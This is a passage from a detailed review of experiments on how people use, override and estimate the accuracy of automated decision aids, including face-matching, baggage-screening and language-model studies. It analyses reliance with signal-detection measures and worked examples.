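| With a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 45% |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 37% |
| Wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 50% |
| Wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 47% |

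The improvements were large, between 0.73 and 1.46 standard deviations, and people who received no help didn't improve. But no group did clearly better than someone who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, which would close half of the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's. In the dot experiments, people closed about two-thirds of the gap.

With the 97.6% aid, people made about six times as many errors as they would have made by copying its answers. Copying was close to the best they could do. If their errors had been independent of the aid's, perfect use of its answers would have raised accuracy only to 97.7%. Even that small gain may have been out of reach, because pairs that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the software on which Carragher and Hancock based the aid. Shared errors can't explain why people scored below the aid, because they could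 have matched its accuracy by always copying it.

The group that saw similarity scores could have gotten every pair right by reversing the aid's answer for scores from 0.45 to 0.55 and following it otherwise. The scores ran from 0 to 1, and the aid answered "same" above 0.50. Its only two errors in each set of 84 pairs had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any of its correct answers. People knew the threshold but not where the errors were, and the scores did not significantly improve their accuracy.

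People didn't beat the aid when its errors were obvious, either. In the fifth row of the table, the aid was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly when working alone. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct those errors and follow the aid elsewhere. But people still did worse than the aid, because they sometimes accepted its errors and overrode many of its correct answers.

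*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared these results with the same kind of rules as in the dot experiments and found that people came closest to the least efficient ones. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) found a similar result when people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with a 93% accurate aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip rule and stayed much the same across three experiments that varied how common the knives were, how certain people could be about what to look for, and when the aid gave its answer.

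### Why people fall short

There are two main accounts of how people decide when to override an aid. In the first, people shift their cutoffs in favor of the aid's answer, though less than they should, and override it when their own evidence is strong. In the second, they defer to the aid in some share of disagreements regardless of their own evidence, so they are as likely to override when unsure as when sure. Probability matching is the special case of the second account in which that share equals the aid's accuracy.

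Both accounts fitted the data from the dot experiments about equally well. The random-deferral account fitted best if people's deferral rates were spread evenly from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley thought implausible. They preferred the cutoff account, partly because people also move their cutoffs too little when base rates or payoffs change.

Weak aids provide a better test of probability matching. Carragher and Hancock also gave some people an aid that was right on only 54.8% of faces. These people were 73.9% accurate alone. If they had deferred to the aid in 54.8% of disagreements, their accuracy would have fallen to 63%. Their actual accuracy with the aid was 73.6%, so they can't have been matching. People also can't be deferring at the same rate to every aid. Deferring in 45% of disagreements would explain the result with the 92.9% accurate aid, but it would have lowered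 accuracy with the weak aid to 65%.

People also avoided harm from the weak aid when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. Their accuracy hardly changed, so they seem to have noticed the aid's poor performance themselves.

Both accounts may be incomplete. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, had people classify sets of numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best fit to the results was a mixture in which people sometimes use a shifted cutoff and sometimes defer to the aid. If so, getting people to move their cutoffs further would fix only part of the problem.

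These models describe a pattern of choices but don't explain the motive. One possible motive is that people want to stay involved. Someone who copies the aid every time may feel that they are not doing the task, and the instructions encouraged that view. People in the dot experiments were told they were free to disagree with the aid, and people in the face experiments were told to correct it when they thought it was wrong. None of these experiments compared such instructions with advice to copy the aid unless nearly certain, so they cannot show how much the instructions mattered.

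Some people thought they were better than the aid. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, looked again at 101 people who had used the 97.6% aid. Of these, 29 thought they were better at matching faces than a computer system. The aid improved those 29 people's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and the others' by 10.2. They were asked after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how it had gone. But in a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate aid, people who trusted automation more, relative to themselves, also gained more from the aid.

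Distrust explains at most part of the shortfall, however, because even people who said they trusted the aid averaged below 95%. A few people reached 100%, so the task did not prevent anyone from successfully combining their own judgement with the aid's.

### Would professionals do better?

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who received the same small payment however well they did. The best direct comparison with professionals is *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives, and half of each group had an aid with a reliability of 75%. The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

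Students with the aid had a higher d′ than students without it. Screeners showed no such benefit, even though they followed the aid's answers more often than the students did. The analysis included only 15 people in each of the four groups, so a modest benefit for screeners could have gone unnoticed. The screeners were also better at the task to begin with and had less to gain. Chavaillaz and colleagues did not calculate the best possible performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether screeners use an aid more or less efficiently than students.

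Professional experience may not help much with matching faces. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another, passport officers used real face-recognition software that listed the eight most similar faces from a large database, and they chose wrongly on more than half of the trials.

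The simulated aids are another limitation. The real software behind the face experiments classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to invent its errors. They also told participants that the system was a simulation created for the experiment, and people might defer more readily to a product that their employer had tested.

The dot task's artificial images are less of a worry, since people did worse with faces and luggage. Those two tasks may be less suited to an exact benchmark, because people and the aid are more likely to err on the same images when some are hard for both.

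The evidence from medical images is harder to interpret. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people's d′ was highest when the software's prompts were correct, lower when there was no software, and lowest when the prompts were wrong. An ideal user would show the same pattern. In the dot task, the ideal user is right on 84% of images without the aid, 99% when the aid is right, and 38% when it is wrong. Judging whether people use the software well would require comparing their overall performance with the best possible, given their own d′ and the software's hit and false-alarm rates.

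## Can people tell the aid's correct advice from its wrong advice?

People in the dot and face experiments would have been more accurate if they had copied the aid every time. They may have rejected too much advice, or chosen poorly which advice to reject. Telling people to trust the aid more would fix only the first problem.

Langer and colleagues treat oversight of an aid as a detection task, which can separate the two faults. With correct advice as the signal, d′ measures advice discrimination, or how well a person tells the aid's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. The cutoff measures how willing the person is to accept advice, whether correct or wrong.

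Let the hit rate, H, be the share of correct advice that a person accepts when it contradicts their own answer, and the false-alarm rate, F, the share of wrong advice that they accept when it does. Berger and colleagues assume that the person's errors are independent of the aid's and that people never abandon an answer the aid agrees with. The accuracy of the person and the aid together is then:

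*ah* + (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − F) + *a*(1 − *h*)H

The three terms are the numbers of cases where both are right, where the person rejects wrong advice, and where the person accepts correct advice. In the running example, their sum is 72 + 8(1 − F) + 18H cases out of 100. The table shows the result for two levels of discrimination and three levels of willingness, where *c* is again the position of the cutoff.

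| Advice discrimination | Reluctant to accept (*c* = 0.63) | Neutral (*c* = 0) | Willing to accept (*c* = −0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.43 | 84.5% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| d′ = 1.5 | 89.2% | 92.1% | 92.9% |

A reluctant person with good discrimination is about as accurate as a willing person with poor discrimination, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which fault someone has.

To beat the aid, a person must make more right overrides than wrong ones. This happens when:

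(1 − F) / (1 − H) > odds(*a*) / odds(*h*)

In the running example, the person must reject wrong advice more than 2.25 times as often as correct advice.

### What people do when the aid contradicts them

Berger and colleagues estimated these rates from their ten data sets, which contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. When the aid contradicted people and was right (21% of all cases), they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong (13%), they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

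In 100 cases, people therefore gained 7.1 correct answers by switching to the aid's answer and kept 10.4 by keeping their own. They were right in 17.5 of the 34 disagreements, or 52%. Always following the aid would have made them right in 62% of the disagreements, and never following it in 38%.

People accepted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63 (top left cell of the table). They were reluctant to accept any advice and only slightly more willing to accept it when it was right. They rejected wrong advice 1.2 times as often as correct advice, and would have needed a ratio above 1.6 to beat these aids.

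When people are this poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, their best policy is to accept nearly all of it. Someone with a d′ of 0.43 and an ideal cutoff would accept 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would be right in 63% of disagreements, compared with 62% if they always followed the aid.

These figures are averages across very different tasks, and a d′ calculated from averaged rates tends to be too low. If people had a d′ of 1 on two tasks but were very willing to accept advice on one (*c* = −1) and very reluctant on the other (*c* = 1), the averaged rates would give a d′ of only 0.62. For four of the data sets, Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance by comparing people who saw advice with others who didn't.

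The main problem differed between tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the aid 87%, so accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the aid 84%. Their willingness to accept advice was already close to neutral, and they mainly needed better discrimination between correct and wrong advice. Explanations of the aid's answers did not consistently improve discrimination in the four data sets that tested them.

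### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a scheme they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an aid each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the aid's answer.

This scheme was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate of the gain is 4.45 points. If everyone's errors are independent, the scheme's accuracy is:

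*h*(2*a* + *h* − 2*ah*)

For the running example this gives the 92.8% that two people and an aid reach by majority vote.

Berger and colleagues attribute the gain to people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to accept advice. Judging by the averages, reluctance seems to matter much more. The second person sided with the aid 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice, but the *c* is −0.31, so the second person sided with the aid far more often than they did. If people who saw the advice had kept their d′ of 0.43 but had a *c* of −0.31, they would have been right in 61% of disagreements, compared with 62% for the second person.

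On average, the scheme is about as accurate as always following the aid, which would also achieve 62%. In individual data sets, the scheme sometimes did better than the aid and sometimes worse. It is still useful where the law or an employer requires a person to approve each decision.

The scheme needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so it uses more human labour than the method it was compared with. Berger and colleagues simulated the scheme by pairing answers that people had already given alone. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might judge it differently.

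People with advice did better than the scheme in some situations:

- **The tie-breaker is close to guessing.** When hotel reviewers saw the aid's answer along with its accuracy, they beat the scheme by 6 points.
- **The tie-breaker is weak for the task.** With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, people did 1 to 3 points worse than they did with advice. With one from the top third, they did 6 to 17 points better, so it makes sense to save the best experts for breaking ties.
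- **The aid is wrong.** In these cases the scheme was right about 12 points less often than people with advice. An organisation that worries most about the aid's errors may therefore prefer to give advice, even though overall accuracy is lower.

### What a more accurate aid would change

The aids in these data sets are old. The hotel-review classifier comes from a 2019 study and the rest from studies published between 2021 and 2024. The only chatbot is ChatGPT 3.5, which judged 52% of news headlines correctly if "unsure" counts as wrong. The other aids were right 67% to 87% of the time.

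The next table shows how the comparison would change with better aids, assuming a person with *h* = 0.8, independent errors, and the same acceptance rates of 34% and 20%.

| Aid's accuracy | Person with advice | Second person breaks ties | Always follow the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 70% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 92.8% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 94.4% | 95% |
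| 99% | 86.6% | 95.7% | 99% |

Improving the aid's accuracy from 80% to 99% would add only 4.4 points to the accuracy of a person who kept accepting advice at these rates. People might accept more advice from a better aid, which would raise the second column. But beating the aid also becomes much harder, because at 99% this person must be about 25 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. They could do it by rejecting half of the wrong advice and 2% of the correct advice, which takes a d′ of about 2.1.

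### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong cases

d′ measures how well people discriminate, but not how many correct answers they lose by discriminating poorly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure that loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the aid's answer.

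Suppose the 26 disagreements in the running example are of two kinds that a person can tell apart. In 10 unusual cases, the person is right 6 times and the aid 4 times. In the other 16, the aid is right 14 times and the person twice. The ideal decision-maker overrides the aid in the unusual cases and follows it in the rest, which gives 92 correct answers out of 100. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 16 out of 26, or 62%.

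Anna follows the aid in 16 disagreements too, but chooses them at random, and gets about 86 cases right. Ben follows it in only 8 disagreements, all of them ordinary cases, and also gets 86 right. Anna relies on the aid the right amount but in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues would call her shortfall of 6 correct answers discrimination loss. Ben chose the best 8 cases but followed the aid too rarely, so his shortfall is all reliance loss. To separate the two losses, they calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the aid as often as the person did.

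Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow its advice.

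In another experiment, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better at the task than they were that even the ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that such an experiment is a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other. In the third experiment, people predicted rearrests. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on the AI the right amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

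The size of the discrimination losses is uncertain. Almost every case in these experiments was unique, so the data cannot show how often the AI was right in identical cases. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the same cases it is scored on, which overstates how well it could do. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

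### Why scoring reliance by outcomes can mislead

Calling every acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance blames people for sound decisions that turned out badly. It can also lead to the wrong remedy.

In the running example, a person who accepts 90% of the aid's correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice when it contradicts them scores 89.8%, just below the aid's 90%. In 100 cases, they wrongly accept advice 6.4 times and wrongly reject it 1.8 times. Judged by these outcomes, the person seems to over-rely on the aid, and a researcher might warn them to be more sceptical.

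But the person's d′ is only 0.44. If the warning lowers their acceptance of wrong advice to 70%, it will also lower their acceptance of correct advice to about 83%, and accuracy will fall to 89.4%. If they instead accept 98% of correct advice and 95% of wrong advice, accuracy will rise to 90.0%. This person should rely on the aid more, even though most of their errors come from accepting its advice. Guo and colleagues cite published studies in which people also scored below the AI alone, even though their largest loss came from accepting its mistakes.

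Outcome scoring also treats all mistakes alike. If the aid has a 51% chance of being right and the person has a 49% chance, choosing either answer is reasonable. Overriding the aid when it has a 99% chance of being right is a much worse decision, but each override counts as one error if the aid turns out to be right.

### How many overrides are too many?

A person who overrides an aid too often cannot improve on its accuracy. An aid with *a* = 0.9 makes 10 errors in 100 cases. Someone who overrides it 20 times can at best correct all 10 errors while spoiling 10 correct answers, so accuracy stays at 90%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that for yes-or-no decisions a person can beat the aid only if they follow it in more than a fraction 2*a* − 1 of cases and make more right overrides than wrong ones.

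In the running example, the person disagrees with the aid in 26 of 100 cases and must follow its advice in at least 7 of those to have any chance of being more accurate than the aid. If the aid is 99% accurate, a person who overrides it two or more times in 100 cases can't do better than the aid.

People can reach the same accuracy by using an aid's advice in very different ways. Suppose people follow half of a 70% accurate aid's advice at random and so score 50%. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they override is all correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, but only the first has taught people to recognise any correct advice.

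Small experiments can also make people look better at telling correct advice from wrong advice than they are. If an aid gets 7 out of 10 cases right and someone overrides it in 3 cases chosen at random, they have an 18% chance of beating it. If the aid gets 6 out of 10 right and they override it in one random case, they have a 40% chance.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following the aid more often than it is right. A person with no evidence of their own who always follows a 90% accurate aid is over-relying by this definition, but relying on it exactly as much as they should by Guo and colleagues' definition. A report that people "over-rely" on an aid therefore means little without a definition.

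### Results across hundreds of experiments

If people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, a person with an aid should usually score between the person alone and the aid alone. Reviews of the research find this pattern on average.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answers did not significantly change the 0.23 gap.

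Whether combining people with an AI improved performance depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

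Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Reluctance to accept advice could explain part of the difference, even if discrimination stays the same. With acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice, a person with *h* = 0.8 using an aid with *a* = 0.9 scores 5.5 points below the aid alone. With the two accuracies swapped, the person scores only 0.9 points below their unaided score. But reluctance can't explain the bird result, because people there gained 9 points over their unaided score.

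Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies may have differed in other ways. The review mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, so it is only indirect evidence about overriding.

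The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn which advice to trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers during the experiment. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases and no practice. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination of person and aid scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two. When people received both explanations and correct answers, the combination scored 0.30 above, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and is compatible with no benefit. None of the papers had randomly assigned people to learn the answers or not, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. People in the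 dot experiments also learned the correct answers and still did worse than the aid.

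## How do people form a belief about how accurate the aid is?

The calculations so far treat the aid's accuracy as known. In practice, users have to estimate it from what someone tells them, whether its answers turn out to be right, or how often it agrees with them.

A poor estimate of the aid's accuracy can reverse the decision. In the running example, the aid is wrong in 31% of disagreements, so the person should follow it. Someone who believed the aid was right only 74% of the time would estimate that it is wrong in 58% of disagreements and override it in all of them.

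### What twenty graded cases can show

Suppose a user checks 20 of the aid's answers and finds that 18 are right. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule, the probability of each accuracy *x* is now proportional to *x*¹⁸(1 − *x*)². This is a beta distribution with an average of 19/22, or 86%, and a 95% probability that the accuracy is between 70% and 97%.

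For a person with *h* = 0.8, an aid at the bottom of that range is wrong in 63% of disagreements, and an aid at the top is wrong in 11%. There is an 18% chance that the aid is less accurate than the person. If the person checks 200 answers and finds 180 right, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%, and the aid is almost certainly more accurate than the person.

A user learns even less about rare errors from 20 cases. An aid that makes a dangerous mistake once in 200 cases has a 90% chance of making none in 20. A user would have to check about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If one case in 100 has the condition, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will have it, and an aid that always answers "absent" would then have a perfect record.

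People never see some of the outcomes that would show whether an aid was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that never learns how a student it rejected would have done. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and an aid recommends rejecting every bad applicant and half of the good ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but if the college follows it, every student who enrolls will do well and the aid will seem to be always right.

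### Grading the aid by one's own answers

Without the correct answers, people can still compare the aid's answers with their own. A person who counts the aid as right whenever it agrees with them sees a match rate of:

match rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

In the running example, the person and the aid agree in 74% of cases (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), so the person believes the 90% accurate aid is only 74% accurate. The person counts as aid errors the 18 cases in 100 where the aid is right and they are wrong, and also credits the aid for the 2 errors they share.

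The bias grows as the person's accuracy, *h*, falls, because the match rate's margin over 50% equals the aid's margin multiplied by 2*h* − 1.

| Person's accuracy | Match rate with a 70% aid | With a 90% aid | With a 99% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% | 89% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 79% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

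A person who is right 60% of the time would hardly notice if someone replaced a 90% aid with a 99% one.

People who know their own accuracy can correct for the bias:

*a* = (match rate − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1)

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time (*h* = 0.8) and their answers match the aid's in 74% of cases. They would then correctly estimate the aid's accuracy at 90%. But if they think they are right 90% of the time, they will estimate the aid's accuracy at 80% and conclude that they are better than the aid. Overconfidence therefore also makes people underrate the aid. Even with the right value of *h*, the person needs about six times as many cases to get an equally precise estimate as they would if they had the correct answers.

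People can estimate the aid's accuracy better if they count how often it agrees with them only on cases they feel sure about. The person in the earlier example feels sure of half their answers and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. If the aid is 90% accurate on both halves, the match rate is 86% on the first and 62% on the second. The 86% is much closer to the aid's true accuracy, but only because this person's confidence is well founded.

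The match rate rises when the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. It equals 1 − *a* − *h* + 2*q*, where *q* is again the share of cases that both get right. In the running example, the match rate is 86% when *q* is 0.78. When *q* is 0.80, it is 90%, which happens to be the aid's true accuracy.

Shared mistakes do more harm when a person is choosing between aids. Suppose the person and a second aid are each right 80% of the time, and the aid repeats 18 of the person's 20 errors in every 100 cases. This aid agrees with the person in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for the aid that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors. Someone who chose the aid that agreed with them more often would pick the second aid, which could correct 2 of their errors, over the first, which could correct 18.

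Lu and Yin created almost exactly this situation in their first experiment. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, they picked cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer. This majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Each participant saw advice from one of three models. All three models were right in 14 cases, but one agreed with the majority answer in 8 cases, one in 14 and one in all 20. Nobody learned the correct answers. Everyone then made the same ten harder predictions with the same advice.

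People whose model had agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate. They also switched to its answer more often when it contradicted them on the harder predictions, with a gap of about half a standard deviation between the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups. But in the first 20 cases, the model that people later followed least had been right on all six cases that most people got wrong, and the model they followed most had made the same six errors as the majority.

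In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People relied more on the 80% model, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer had a significant overall effect. With the 80% model, reliance seemed slightly lower after more agreement, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with an accurate model start to doubt themselves. The match-rate formula supports that inference if errors are independent, because someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model half the time must be doing no better than guessing, and someone who agrees with it 80% of the time must always be right.

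### What people do with a stated accuracy

A stated accuracy can save people from having to guess how accurate an aid is, if it applies to their cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) showed 1,994 people a model's predictions about speed dating. They told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in a large data set. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, each person saw their own score and the model's, which was always 16 out of 20.

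Before that feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others. Those told nothing behaved much like those told 60% or 70%. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

Whether people should have given 20 cases so much weight depends on how similar those cases were to the 500 test cases behind the stated figures. If they were of the same kind, adding 16 correct answers out of 20 to 475 out of 500 would lower the estimate only from 95% to 94.4%. But a model that is right 95% of the time gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a user has some reason to suspect that the new cases are different.

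Yin and colleagues then varied the model's score in an experiment with 757 people, who were told that the model was right either 60% or 90% of the time. When it scored 20 out of 20, people who had been told 90% still followed it more than those told 60%. When it scored 11 out of 20, the difference was no longer significant. It made sense to drop the 90% claim after that score, since a 90% accurate model would do that badly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sets of 20. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the claim still had an effect after a score of 11.

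Yin and colleagues found that individuals tended to come to trust the model more if it scored higher than they did, unless it scored far below its stated accuracy. Comparing the two scores is sensible, but 20 cases are too few to do it reliably. In the running example, the person would score at least as well as the aid in about a quarter of sets of 20 cases.

Experience with an aid corrects some false claims about its reliability better than others. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, had people work with a 75% reliable system while doing a second task. They told people the system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, and ran one experiment over two days and another over four. People told 90% estimated its reliability roughly correctly after the first day, but those told 60% still underestimated it at the end.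 The groups differed little in how they used the system, perhaps because the second task left them too busy to act on their doubts.

The way a display shows reliability also affects how well people use the aid. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian military research on devices that help soldiers tell friend from foe. Soldiers' use of such a device depends on how far they trust it, but in the experiments trust did not always match reliability. People discriminated better when the image on the display degraded as the information became less reliable. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information instead of showing it separately.

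People who know an aid's error rates may not use them as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21 and then saw an AI's recommendation. About half knew the AI's accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21, while the rest knew nothing about it. Both groups revised their beliefs in the same broad patterns, and a model based on Bayes' rule fitted each group worse than two alternative models did.

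### Early errors and obvious errors

People often expect too much of an aid at first and then too little. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews research suggesting that users tend to assume an aid will outperform them until it makes a mistake. If they think it has missed something they saw, they may stop using it, even after hearing that it does better than they do. Yin and colleagues cite a simulated factory task in which people's trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, but failures affected trust more than successes did.

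Giving errors more weight than correct answers is partly rational. Suppose someone believes an aid is 90% accurate because it got 18 of 20 answers right. Another correct answer raises the estimate to 19/21, or 90.5%, while an error lowers it to 18/21, or 85.7%. The error shifts the estimate nine times as far because, at 90% accuracy, an error is one-ninth as likely as a correct answer.

If the aid isn't changing, the order of its errors should not affect a user's estimate of its accuracy. But early errors can leave that estimate too low if they make the user stop using the aid. An aid with *a* = 0.9 has a 41% chance of making at least one error in its first five cases. A user who stops at that point will never see the successes that would have corrected their opinion, whereas a user who starts with five correct answers will continue and see the errors later.

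How much an obvious error reveals depends on whether the aid finds the same cases hard as people do. Suppose a user wonders whether an aid is 70% or 90% accurate, and half the cases are easy for people:

| | 70% aid's error rate | 90% aid's error rate | Likelihood ratio of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, if the aid finds them easy too | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Hard cases, if the aid finds them hard too | 50% | 19% | 2.6 |
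| Any case, if human difficulty is irrelevant to the aid | 30% | 10% | 3 |

If the same cases are hard for the aid and for people, one error on a case that people find easy is strong evidence that the aid is the worse one. Otherwise, that error is no more informative than any other, and a user who treats it as strong evidence will override the aid too often.

People seem to expect AI to resemble them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show directly that people expect AI to make human errors.

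Swanson also describes two ways of making people less quick to reject an aid. One is to tell them how well they and the aid have each done, so they see their own errors too. The other is to explain why the aid sometimes fails, but this can make people rely on it too much. People who heard such an explanation relied on a less reliable aid as much as on a more reliable one.

### From one question to another

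People often have to guess how well a language model will do on a task they haven't tried it on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law and arithmetic.

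For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict when they would. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people would learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry from a correct answer to a basic question about colour, but would be more likely to revise their view after a wrong one.

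These inferences can be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can therefore be worse for its users. Adapting an example from Vafa and colleagues, suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if users recognise the first model's limits and ask it only arithmetic questions, its answers will always be right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, its answers will be right two-thirds of the time.

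Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models by scoring how well people's predicted expectations matched each model's actual answers. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrongly trusting an answer counted 99 times as much as wrongly rejecting one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. This is weak evidence that it was the worst, because the other models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. All eight models are also long out of date.

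Experience may not correct these expectations quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also overestimated the AI relative to themselves, whereas *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated imperfect automation. If people grade an aid by their own answers, that would explain underestimates, but it could explain overestimates only if they and the aid share many errors.

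Someone who uses a language model for several kinds of work needs a separate record of its accuracy for each. If they check 20 answers spread evenly over four kinds of task, they have only five answers of each kind. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with any accuracy from 54% to nearly 100%.

When the model is updated, its old record becomes less informative. The user can allow for this by counting each old case as a fraction of a new one. If each counts as a tenth, 180 correct answers out of 200 count as 18 out of 20, and the plausible range for the model's accuracy widens from 85%–93% to 70%–97%. A user who has kept the old questions and their correct answers can get a better estimate by testing the new version on them, provided they were not in its training data.

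## How do people revise their judgement when the aid contradicts them?

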